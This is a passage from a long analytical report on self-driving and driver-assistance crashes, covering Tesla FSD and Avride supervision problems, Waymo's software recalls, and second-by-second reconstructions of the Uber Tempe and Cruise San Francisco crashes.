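On those figures, the car travelled about 120 metres between warning and impact. An alert driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked at 0.7 *g* would have hit the barrier at a little over 20 km/h. If the interval was only three seconds, the impact speed would have been about 76 km/h. Xiaomi published its times in whole seconds, too coarse to show which estimate is closer. The driver also had to decide between braking and steering, at night, in an unfamiliar road layout.

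The same problem arises with a Tesla Cybertruck that hit a concrete barrier where a Houston motorway divides, on August 18, 2025. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the logs showed the driver had switched FSD off four seconds before impact, according to Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash*. That may be true, but a driver who realised that the car was heading for the barrier would also switch the system off. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) explains that Tesla itself counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's July letter to Tesla uses a 15-second window.

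In other cases the driver's account is detailed but the data are missing. In February 2025 a new Model 3 left the road in Toney, Alabama, hit a tree and overturned. The driver, identified only as Wally, said that FSD was on and that the steering wheel turned rapidly just after an oncoming car passed. Futurism quotes him as saying, "I did not have any time to react." He needed seven stitches in his chin.

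If the driver's account is right, no supervisor could have prevented the sudden steering. But he could have turned the wheel himself without realising it, for example by tensing as the other car passed. A log of the force on the wheel and the software's steering commands could show which happened. Without such a log, the crash is a reason to investigate sudden steering but only weak evidence of what caused it.

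In a second crash in Alabama, in December 2025, a Model Y left a highway, hit two trees and caught fire, killing its driver. Electrek's *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* reports that driver assistance was on, according to Tesla's data. This is stronger evidence that the system was on than Wally's account, but it doesn't show what made the car leave the road, because a driver can override a system that is on, as happened in the Texas house crash.

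In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was engaged. To explain the crash, investigators would also need to know whether the software detected the sign and whether the driver pressed a pedal.

Other carmakers have had similar problems. Rivian updated its software in 2025 after its driver assistance misclassified a slow vehicle and the driver then failed to maintain control (Parashuraman and Singh Pardesi, 2025). The cause is clearer here than in most of these cases because the update addressed a specific software mistake.

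### When the supervisor is a professional

If the only problem is that owners pay too little attention, trained supervisors should do much better. Avride, an American company developing driverless taxis, provides a partial test. Its software is designed to do all the driving, but on public roads a trained operator sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

NHTSA opened a case on Avride on May 6, 2026, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Investigators watched video of every crash and saw that the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead, or hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The software was driving each time, with an operator supervising, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026). In one crash, an Avride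 car began to move right and hit a heavy truck going straight in the next lane, according to the report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

*Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds* reports Avride's response that most of its cars had been moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events. But low speed gives an operator little extra time to react when a car moves sideways. A car drifting at one metre a second towards a vehicle one metre away reaches it in one second, whether both are travelling at 10 mph or 60.

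In August Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. The company acknowledged in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), that sideways manoeuvres could leave its operators "with inadequate time to intervene effectively". Avride had little reason to invent this admission, which answers NHTSA's question for at least one kind of manoeuvre, though on a different system from Tesla's.

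According to the filing, the software could make inaccurate sideways moves "with high confidence", so a warning triggered by low confidence won't help in those cases. By April 27, all of Avride's cars had fixes that restrict lane changes and block them when the software identifies a potential conflict. A later update adds a collision warning, which might give the operator more time to react if it comes early enough.

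### "The driver must always be ready"

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that FSD can't drive the car by itself, and that the driver must be ready to intervene at all times. This position has strengths, since the rule is simple, the driver can override the software, and responsibility is clear. Supervision also often works. When the traffic-law case opened, it covered 58 incidents, 44 of which involved no crash. Some of those drivers probably intervened in time, though in other cases there may have been nothing to hit.

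But Tesla's public messages haven't always matched the rule. In its July letter, NHTSA listed 15 statements and asked Tesla whether each implied more automation than the system has. One was a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, an owner asked about texting while using FSD, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

Even a driver who accepts the rule may be unable to follow it for long. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand, a task meant to resemble radar duty. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to automated industry. She argued that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and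 that it also deprives them of the practice they need to take over well. The decline may be slower in a car, because driving is more varied than watching a dial and traffic helps to hold attention, but a reliable system still gives the driver little to do.

In Florida, another Cybertruck failed to leave a lane that was ending and did not slow or turn until it reached the kerb. It hit the kerb and then a light post. The owner, who followed FSD closely and knew what it required of him, called it a "big fail on my part" and warned other owners how easily they could become complacent, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Cybertruck Crashes Into Light Pole While Using FSD 13.2.4* (2025). Fortune (2025) raised doubts about the date of the crash, so the case depends heavily on his own account.

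The NTSB examined two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords using driver assistance hit other vehicles. Vehicle data showed no braking or steering by either the driver or the system just before impact. Investigators cited the limits of partial automation and weak federal oversight, but they also cited alcohol, so these crashes don't show how a sober, attentive driver would have responded.

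Could better software make supervision more dangerous, by lulling drivers further? Probably not overall, although each remaining error may become more dangerous. The rate of crashes caused by software errors is roughly

*crashes per mile* = *e* × *m*

where *e* is the number of dangerous errors per mile and *m* is the share that drivers fail to catch. Suppose the software makes one such error every 1,000 miles and drivers miss one in 50. That gives one crash every 50,000 miles. If errors become 25 times rarer, drivers would have to miss half of them before crashes returned to the old rate.

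Tesla claims an improvement of that size for FSD version 15, which it began releasing in November 2026, but hasn't explained how it defines the interventions it counts or what it compared them with. In the example, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would go from one dangerous error a month to one about every two years, and few people would be expecting such a rare error when it happened.

The new version could both help and hinder supervision. It displays the turns the software intends to make, which could help a driver spot a mistake sooner, but the driver has to look away from the road to see them. Tesla also made its checks on driver attention less strict in the faster driving modes, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*, and at higher speeds a car travels further during each second of inattention.

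## Driverless cars that enter floods and closed lanes or disregard an officer's signal

A driverless car has no one at the wheel who might catch a mistake, unlike a car with driver assistance, and the company may learn of a bad manoeuvre only afterwards, from recorded data, the police or a passenger. Waymo filed at least eight recalls of its driving software between February 2024 and November 2026. The filings are the most precise public account of such failures, because several of them include what the car had detected before it acted.

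Waymo writes these filings, known as Part 573 reports, and NHTSA publishes them, so the explanations are the company's own. The form has a space for the cause, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on floods, spring roadworks and school buses, and put any explanation under other headings.

Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can carry out a recall by sending out new software or barring the cars from certain roads. In the same three filings, it estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect, because they share the software that made the mistake. This is why it recalled 3,791 vehicles after a single empty car entered a flood.

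### The flooded road

On April 20, 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, Texas, an unoccupied Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo said nobody was hurt and that the event had prompted it to review similar situations.

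This car would have needed more than better detection to stay out of the water. Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on "higher speed roadways", but does not explain why it happens. Several different faults could produce the same behaviour. Cameras and lidar can detect water without showing how deep it is, so the software has to estimate how deep it probably is.

Suppose the planner compares stopping with driving through slowly. If *d* is the probability that the water is too deep, *D* is the cost of entering deep water, and a slow drive through shallow water costs 1, then

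*expected cost of driving through* = (1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × *D*

The car drives in whenever this is lower than the cost of stopping. The figures in the table are invented.

| Fault in the software | *d* | *D* | Cost of driving through | Cost of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100 | 10.9 | 5 | Stops |
| Underestimates the chance of deep water | 3% | 100 | 4.0 | 5 | Drives in |
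| Undervalues the damage | 10% | 30 | 3.9 | 5 | Drives in |
| Overvalues the danger of stopping | 10% | 100 | 10.9 | 12 | Drives in |

The filing's mention of faster roads would fit a system that overestimates the danger of stopping, since a stationary car is more likely to be hit from behind on such roads. It would equally fit a system that underestimates the water's depth, since a car travelling faster has less time to assess it.

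Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. The restrictions keep cars away from places likely to flood but don't change what a car does if it reaches deep water. When it acknowledged the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy and required an amended report describing one.

Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets after the April restrictions, and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas as a result, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of the flooded streets may have been slower ones, which the restrictions were not meant to cover.

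An earlier warning came on April 4, when another empty Waymo got stuck in high water in San Antonio and had to be pulled out, Traffic Technology Today reports. The chronology in Waymo's filing starts with the April 20 event.

### Thirteen drives into roadworks

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. By June 2026 it had recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway roadworks and drive through at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries into roadworks, which fall into two groups with apparently different causes.

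Six of the incidents happened in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars drove past ramp closure signs and into roadworks. Waymo writes that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. That could mean the cameras never picked out the signs, or the software detected them but did not classify them as closing the ramp. The road authority had planned these closures, so a car with an up-to-date list of them wouldn't have needed to read the signs.

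Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events, then lifted the restriction after introducing measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with work under way. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the roadworks.

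That "and/or" leaves open whether a car failed to recognise the roadworks, which would be a gap in its perception, or recognised them and drove in to avoid something else, which would be an error in its priorities. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars fit each explanation, or what the other hazards were.

The priority can be reasonable. If a lorry ahead jackknifes, a good driver may well swerve between cones to avoid it, and software that never crossed a line of cones would hit the lorry. The mistake is allowing the same swerve for a lesser hazard, such as a slow car merging ahead.

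The cones along a closed lane can also be far enough apart for a car to drive between them. US guidance allows a spacing in feet of up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour, which at 65 mph is 130 feet, or about 40 metres. Software that checks only for obstacles will detect a clear path through the gaps. Drivers treat the row as a solid line because they know what the cones are for, and engineers have to build or train that knowledge into the software.

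Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were travelling home to San Francisco in May when their Waymo drove through freeway roadworks, past signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit. "Police in the distance, and it sped up," he said in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential area. Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40.

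Slade may have been in one of the seven cars. His memory of the car speeding up could be mistaken, as the driver's was in the garage-door crash. But it fits Waymo's description of cars driving "at speed" in roadworks, and the remedy included slowing down.

None of the 13 entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Waymo stopped freeway driving again on May 19 and finished installing new software on June 29. The update helps the car recognise roadworks better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when the software detects that the car may be in roadworks. That last change could matter most, because the software no longer has to confirm roadworks before the car slows down.

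Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had strayed into roadworks, and took steps to identify planned closures before cars reached them. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25. Public rides resumed first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### Eleven more in the autumn

The June remedy did not fully fix the problem. Waymo recorded eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The resulting recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet.

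The three entries on November 9 came three days after Waymo tightened its operating limits to keep cars away from freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Unlike new driving software, these limits depend on the company knowing where the closures are, and a car that meets an unlisted closure still runs the same software as before.

Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June update reduced the rate of entries without knowing how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period or, better still, how many closures they met. The company counted 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These counts are similar, but the cars were barred from freeways for part of the spring period, and the driverless fleet grew by about 18% between the flood recall and the November recalls.

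The entries also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 on three dates (five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9). Waymo cars running identical software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas one human driver may well correctly read a row of cones that another misread. A road crew could therefore see several cars come through in one night after months without any.

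Waymo attributes the autumn entries to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, however, called them "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a fleet of thousands of cars can encounter unusual circumstances every week.

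### Patrol cars and the California ban

The day after the three November 9 entries, by Rivers's account, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco caught up with California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. Police use it to clear debris or to slow traffic before it reaches a crash. The Waymo tried to get past and drove briefly on the hard shoulder until the police blocked that too.

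Few drivers learn about traffic breaks in lessons. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first one after moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. He could see that the police wanted him to stay back without knowing the name of the manoeuvre.

It isn't publicly known how the Waymo's software classified the patrol cars. It may have classed them as slow vehicles and the shoulder as a clear path round them, or it may have identified them as police and had no suitable response. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detects that it may be in roadworks. If that was the only relevant change, it would not have helped a car on an open freeway.

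On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the latest events had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. This requirement is broader than the June recall, which concerned roadworks.

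Waymo's statement to CBS News acknowledged the roadworks entries on US 101 and said they had involved no injuries or collisions, but did not mention the patrol cars. The company said it was working with the DMV and would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. When Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on November 19, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

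### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

In Atlanta, a Waymo car passed close to pupils getting off a school bus and then drove along the whole left side of the bus, past the extended stop arm, according to NHTSA. The Austin school district in Texas recorded 19 violations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of these, the car moved off moments after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while the pupil was still in the road.

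Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), contains the fullest explanation in any of these recalls. The software had long included a feature to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature caused no trouble of this kind until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

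After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield, but a new prediction method triggered an old courtesy rule that took priority over the requirement to stay stopped.

Either part might have passed a test on its own, since getting out of a bus's way is sensible and the new prediction method may have been better in most situations. To find this fault, engineers would have had to test the two together, beside a stopped school bus.

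Waymo identified the first known case on September 22, and by November 17 it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. The company linked 12 police citations to the fault, but said that no collisions had resulted and that the cars' sensors for avoiding pedestrians had worked throughout. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, conceded in a statement to NPR that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

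The violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

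The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and roughly nine months of school followed the fix before the query opened. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by two thirds, from ten to just over three.

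Waymo's figure counts citations, so a car can pass a bus illegally without adding to the total. The first case on Waymo's own list, for example, didn't lead to a citation.

Incidents after the fix may also have new causes. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a question about it. A worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB. The error came from the worker, so the courtesy rule may not have played any part. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating other Austin cases, including one on March 25 in which a Waymo passed a bus while children were boarding.

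A different case near a school is easy to confuse with these. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened its own investigation five days later. The collision alone doesn't show that the software chose badly, because a child who steps into the road can leave any driver too little time to react.

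### The officer out of sight

On May 8, 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account of the second November recall, 26E087, comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which says the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the same number as the closed-lane recall.

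Waymo says the car followed the officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed. This explains why the software could no longer detect the signal, but not why the car moved, because an order to stop still applies when a van passes in front of the officer.

Driving software commonly keeps a record of each object it detects and estimates where the object has gone when something blocks the view. If the sensors don't detect the object again after a while, the software deletes the record. This does little harm for a parked car, because the sensors will find it again. Losing an officer's signal to stop matters more, because the signal changes who may move at the junction and stays in force until the officer waves the driverless car on.

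The software needs to record that the junction is under police control and recognise when that control has ended, even if the officer walks off without a final wave. A simple timer won't solve the problem. If the software stores the officer's order for only five seconds, a long lorry can take longer than that to pass, but if it stores the order for five minutes, the car will sit blocking the junction after the police have left.

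AutoSpies concludes that the car apparently forgot the officer's order. That is the most natural reading, but the software could also have kept a record of the signal and given it less weight than its own detection of an empty junction. The software would need a longer memory in the first case and different priorities in the second.

Waymo took far longer to file this recall after the crash than it had taken with the flood recall. It began sending out the update in mid-September, finished on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19, more than six months after the collision. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. When Waymo filed, the update had been fully deployed for less than two weeks, which was too short a time to judge whether it works.

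### When the cars stop instead

Driverless cars can also cause problems by stopping in uncertain situations. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across part of the city, Waymos stopped in the streets, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

At the height of the outage, Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the other cases, of which there were fewer than 64. Some of the stops were unrelated to crossing junctions.

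Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule. Some cars also sent remote staff requests to confirm this, and the outage produced many requests at once. Suppose 70 staff each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 300 requests arrive every minute, the backlog after ten minutes is 1,600, and a car that sends a request then will wait more than 11 minutes. A check that takes a few seconds on an ordinary day can therefore block a street when a whole district loses power.

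### Sorting the failures

KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* lists three more cases from Waymo's older recalls. In February 2024 the company recalled 444 vehicles after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Arizona, minutes apart. The cars had detected the pickup, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, but their software wrongly predicted where it would go.

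A second recall that year covered more than 670 vehicles, after a Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix. Waymo said the software had assigned too little damage to hitting a pole. In the terms of the flood example, the software treated the pole as an obstacle but set the penalty for hitting it too low.

The 2025 recall concerned chains, gates and similar barriers, which the software sometimes failed to detect, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA had been looking at several collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo said its own safety checks had already marked these barriers as an area for improvement when the agency began asking. A thin chain that a person can see may still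 be hard for the software to detect, because it returns few laser pulses and covers few pixels.

The table sorts the cases by what the software had detected. "Misjudged" means that it detected the hazard but got its nature, movement or danger wrong. "Outranked" means that another aim took priority. "Forgotten" means that the car stopped acting on something it had detected earlier. Several classifications are uncertain because they rest on a sentence or two from Waymo. The recalls also cover only some of what goes wrong. Scripps News reports that in June 2026 CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres. Waymo called the incidents it was asked about largely isolated.

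| Case | Best placing | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | Not detected | Little |
| Ramp closure signs, Phoenix, April 2026 | Not detected | The software may have detected the signs without working out what they meant |
| Towed pickup, Arizona | Detected but misjudged | Little |
| Utility pole, Phoenix, May 2024 | Detected but misjudged | The low cost may have let another aim take priority |
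| Flooded road, April 2026 | Detected but misjudged | The danger of stopping may have outranked the water |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Detected but outranked | A wrong prediction set off the courtesy rule |
| Cones, Bay Area, May 2026 | Detected but outranked | Some of the seven cars may not have recognised the roadworks |
| Officer's signal, May 2026 | Forgotten | The software may have kept the signal and overridden it |
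| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Unknown | Waymo's public statements don't separate detection from priority |
| Patrol cars, November 2026 | Unknown | No public account of what the software detected |
| School buses after the update | Mixed or unknown | A remote worker's wrong answer contributed to at least one |
| Power cut, December 2025 | None of the four | The cars stopped and waited when they could have gone |

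## How a cause is established: two crashes reconstructed second by second

In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Investigators of these older crashes obtained the cars' logs, which recorded what the software detected, forecast and planned to do. The logs gave them far more evidence than Waymo's brief public accounts provide. Both programmes have since closed, so the crashes are poor evidence about today's software, but they show how much evidence is needed to explain a crash fully.

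### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on March 18, 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software was approaching at about 44 mph, with an employee at the wheel to supervise. The timeline in this table comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

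| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Forecast of her movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
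| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her from about 107 metres away, but the forecasts were wrong. Whenever the software relabelled an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go.

A simple forecast of sideways movement is

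*y* = *y*₀ + *v* × *t*

where *y*₀ is the object's sideways position now, *v* is its sideways speed and *t* is the number of seconds ahead. To calculate *v* from positions, the software needs at least two of them. After each change of label it had only one, so it fell back on a default. It assumed that unknown objects stay still, and that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane. Both defaults set *v* to zero, so the software repeatedly forecast that a woman walking across the road would not cross it.

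At walking pace, Herzberg would have covered about four metres in the three seconds after the sensors first detected her, more than the width of a lane. A line through her positions over those seconds would have led into the car's path. The Waymo that moved off after traffic hid a police officer may have lost information in a similar way, but the officer was out of view, while Uber's sensors were still detecting Herzberg.

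Uber's designers had also left out jaywalking. The software assigned each type of object a likely goal, but it never gave pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The problem was foreseeable, since Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

Adding this goal alone might not have saved Herzberg, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her distance from a crosswalk, but doesn't explain how location affected the labelling. Keeping her earlier positions would have helped, whatever label the software gave her.

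A person who can't tell whether a dark shape is a car or a bicycle can still see that it is crossing the road. Uber's software lacked this basic common sense, but the gap came from a specific tracking rule, which Uber's engineers had changed by the time testing resumed nine months later.

### A second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around Herzberg, and the software classed the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in any emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The delay was meant to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. False alarms also make phantom braking hard to eliminate. The car gave the operator no alert when the delay began, and it travelled about 19 metres during that second.

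Even then, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

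That left the operator as the main safeguard. For about five of the last six seconds before the crash, she had looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records showed her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In a later visibility test at the site, police could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

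The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked the video of its operators. The operator's inattention explains why nobody corrected the software's mistake, but not why the software made it.

Uber stopped testing in Arizona and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in the car. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks.

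### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman walked into a San Francisco street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) later sent a California regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

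Cruise's software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, and its forecasts of their movements were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. It didn't account for the possibility that a collision between them might throw one of them into that path.

The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, which was also the last moment when braking could have prevented the second collision. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

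Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. It estimated that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least another 1.1 seconds to brake to a stop, so a driver reacting to the Nissan's impact would have needed at least 3.1 seconds. A driver who saw that the Nissan was about to hit her might have slowed sooner, and Exponent counted the software's failure to anticipate that collision as a contributing factor.

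The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, with the woman underneath. It stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her.

Two errors combined to make the car move. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used to locate a collision could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was meant to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the stored map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled, so the software did not classify the car's position as a place to stop.

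Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, though by its own account, correcting either error would have kept the car still. The different labels may reflect how serious each error was.

Changes in how the software classified an object were a major factor in the Tempe crash, but they did not affect the Cruise robotaxi's response after impact. Cruise's collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian.

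A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car made its final stop because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Anyone who saw a person fall in front of the car and disappear would suspect that she was underneath. Cruise's software did not make that everyday inference, but a simpler rule, to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person, would have protected her anyway. Cruise issued a recall that November to keep its cars stationary after such crashes.

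Exponent's account is less independent than NTSB's, because Cruise hired the firm. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Still, the annex contains findings that embarrassed Cruise, including the map error and the fact that the system missed the pedestrian's legs.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because of what the company had failed to tell regulators. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved the remaining work into driver assistance.

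### Replaying the logs

Both investigations relied on log replay, which plays back what the sensors recorded alongside what each stage of the software produced. Exponent's staff spent several days at Cruise going through the crash frame by frame. The NTSB asked Uber for a playback and used it to build its timeline. By comparing the stages, investigators found that Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg and that the forecast was at fault.

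Engineers can also feed the recorded sensor data into different software. Uber did this with a version from September 2018, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The newer software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

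This suggests that Uber's changes would have saved her, but it doesn't show which one. The new version kept an object's earlier positions, no longer delayed braking for a second, and included other changes. Uber itself ran the test and reported the result.

A replay becomes less accurate once the new software acts differently from the old. If the car brakes four seconds early, it is soon in a different place from the car that made the recording, so the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would capture. Engineers then need a simulator to generate the missing views.

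### Changing one thing at a time

In a counterfactual simulation, engineers change part of an event, rerun it, and check whether the outcome changes. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash to find out what its own emergency braking would have done. Because nobody knew exactly how Herzberg would have moved, Volvo ran 20 versions with different walking speeds and angles. The car avoided her in 17, often because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

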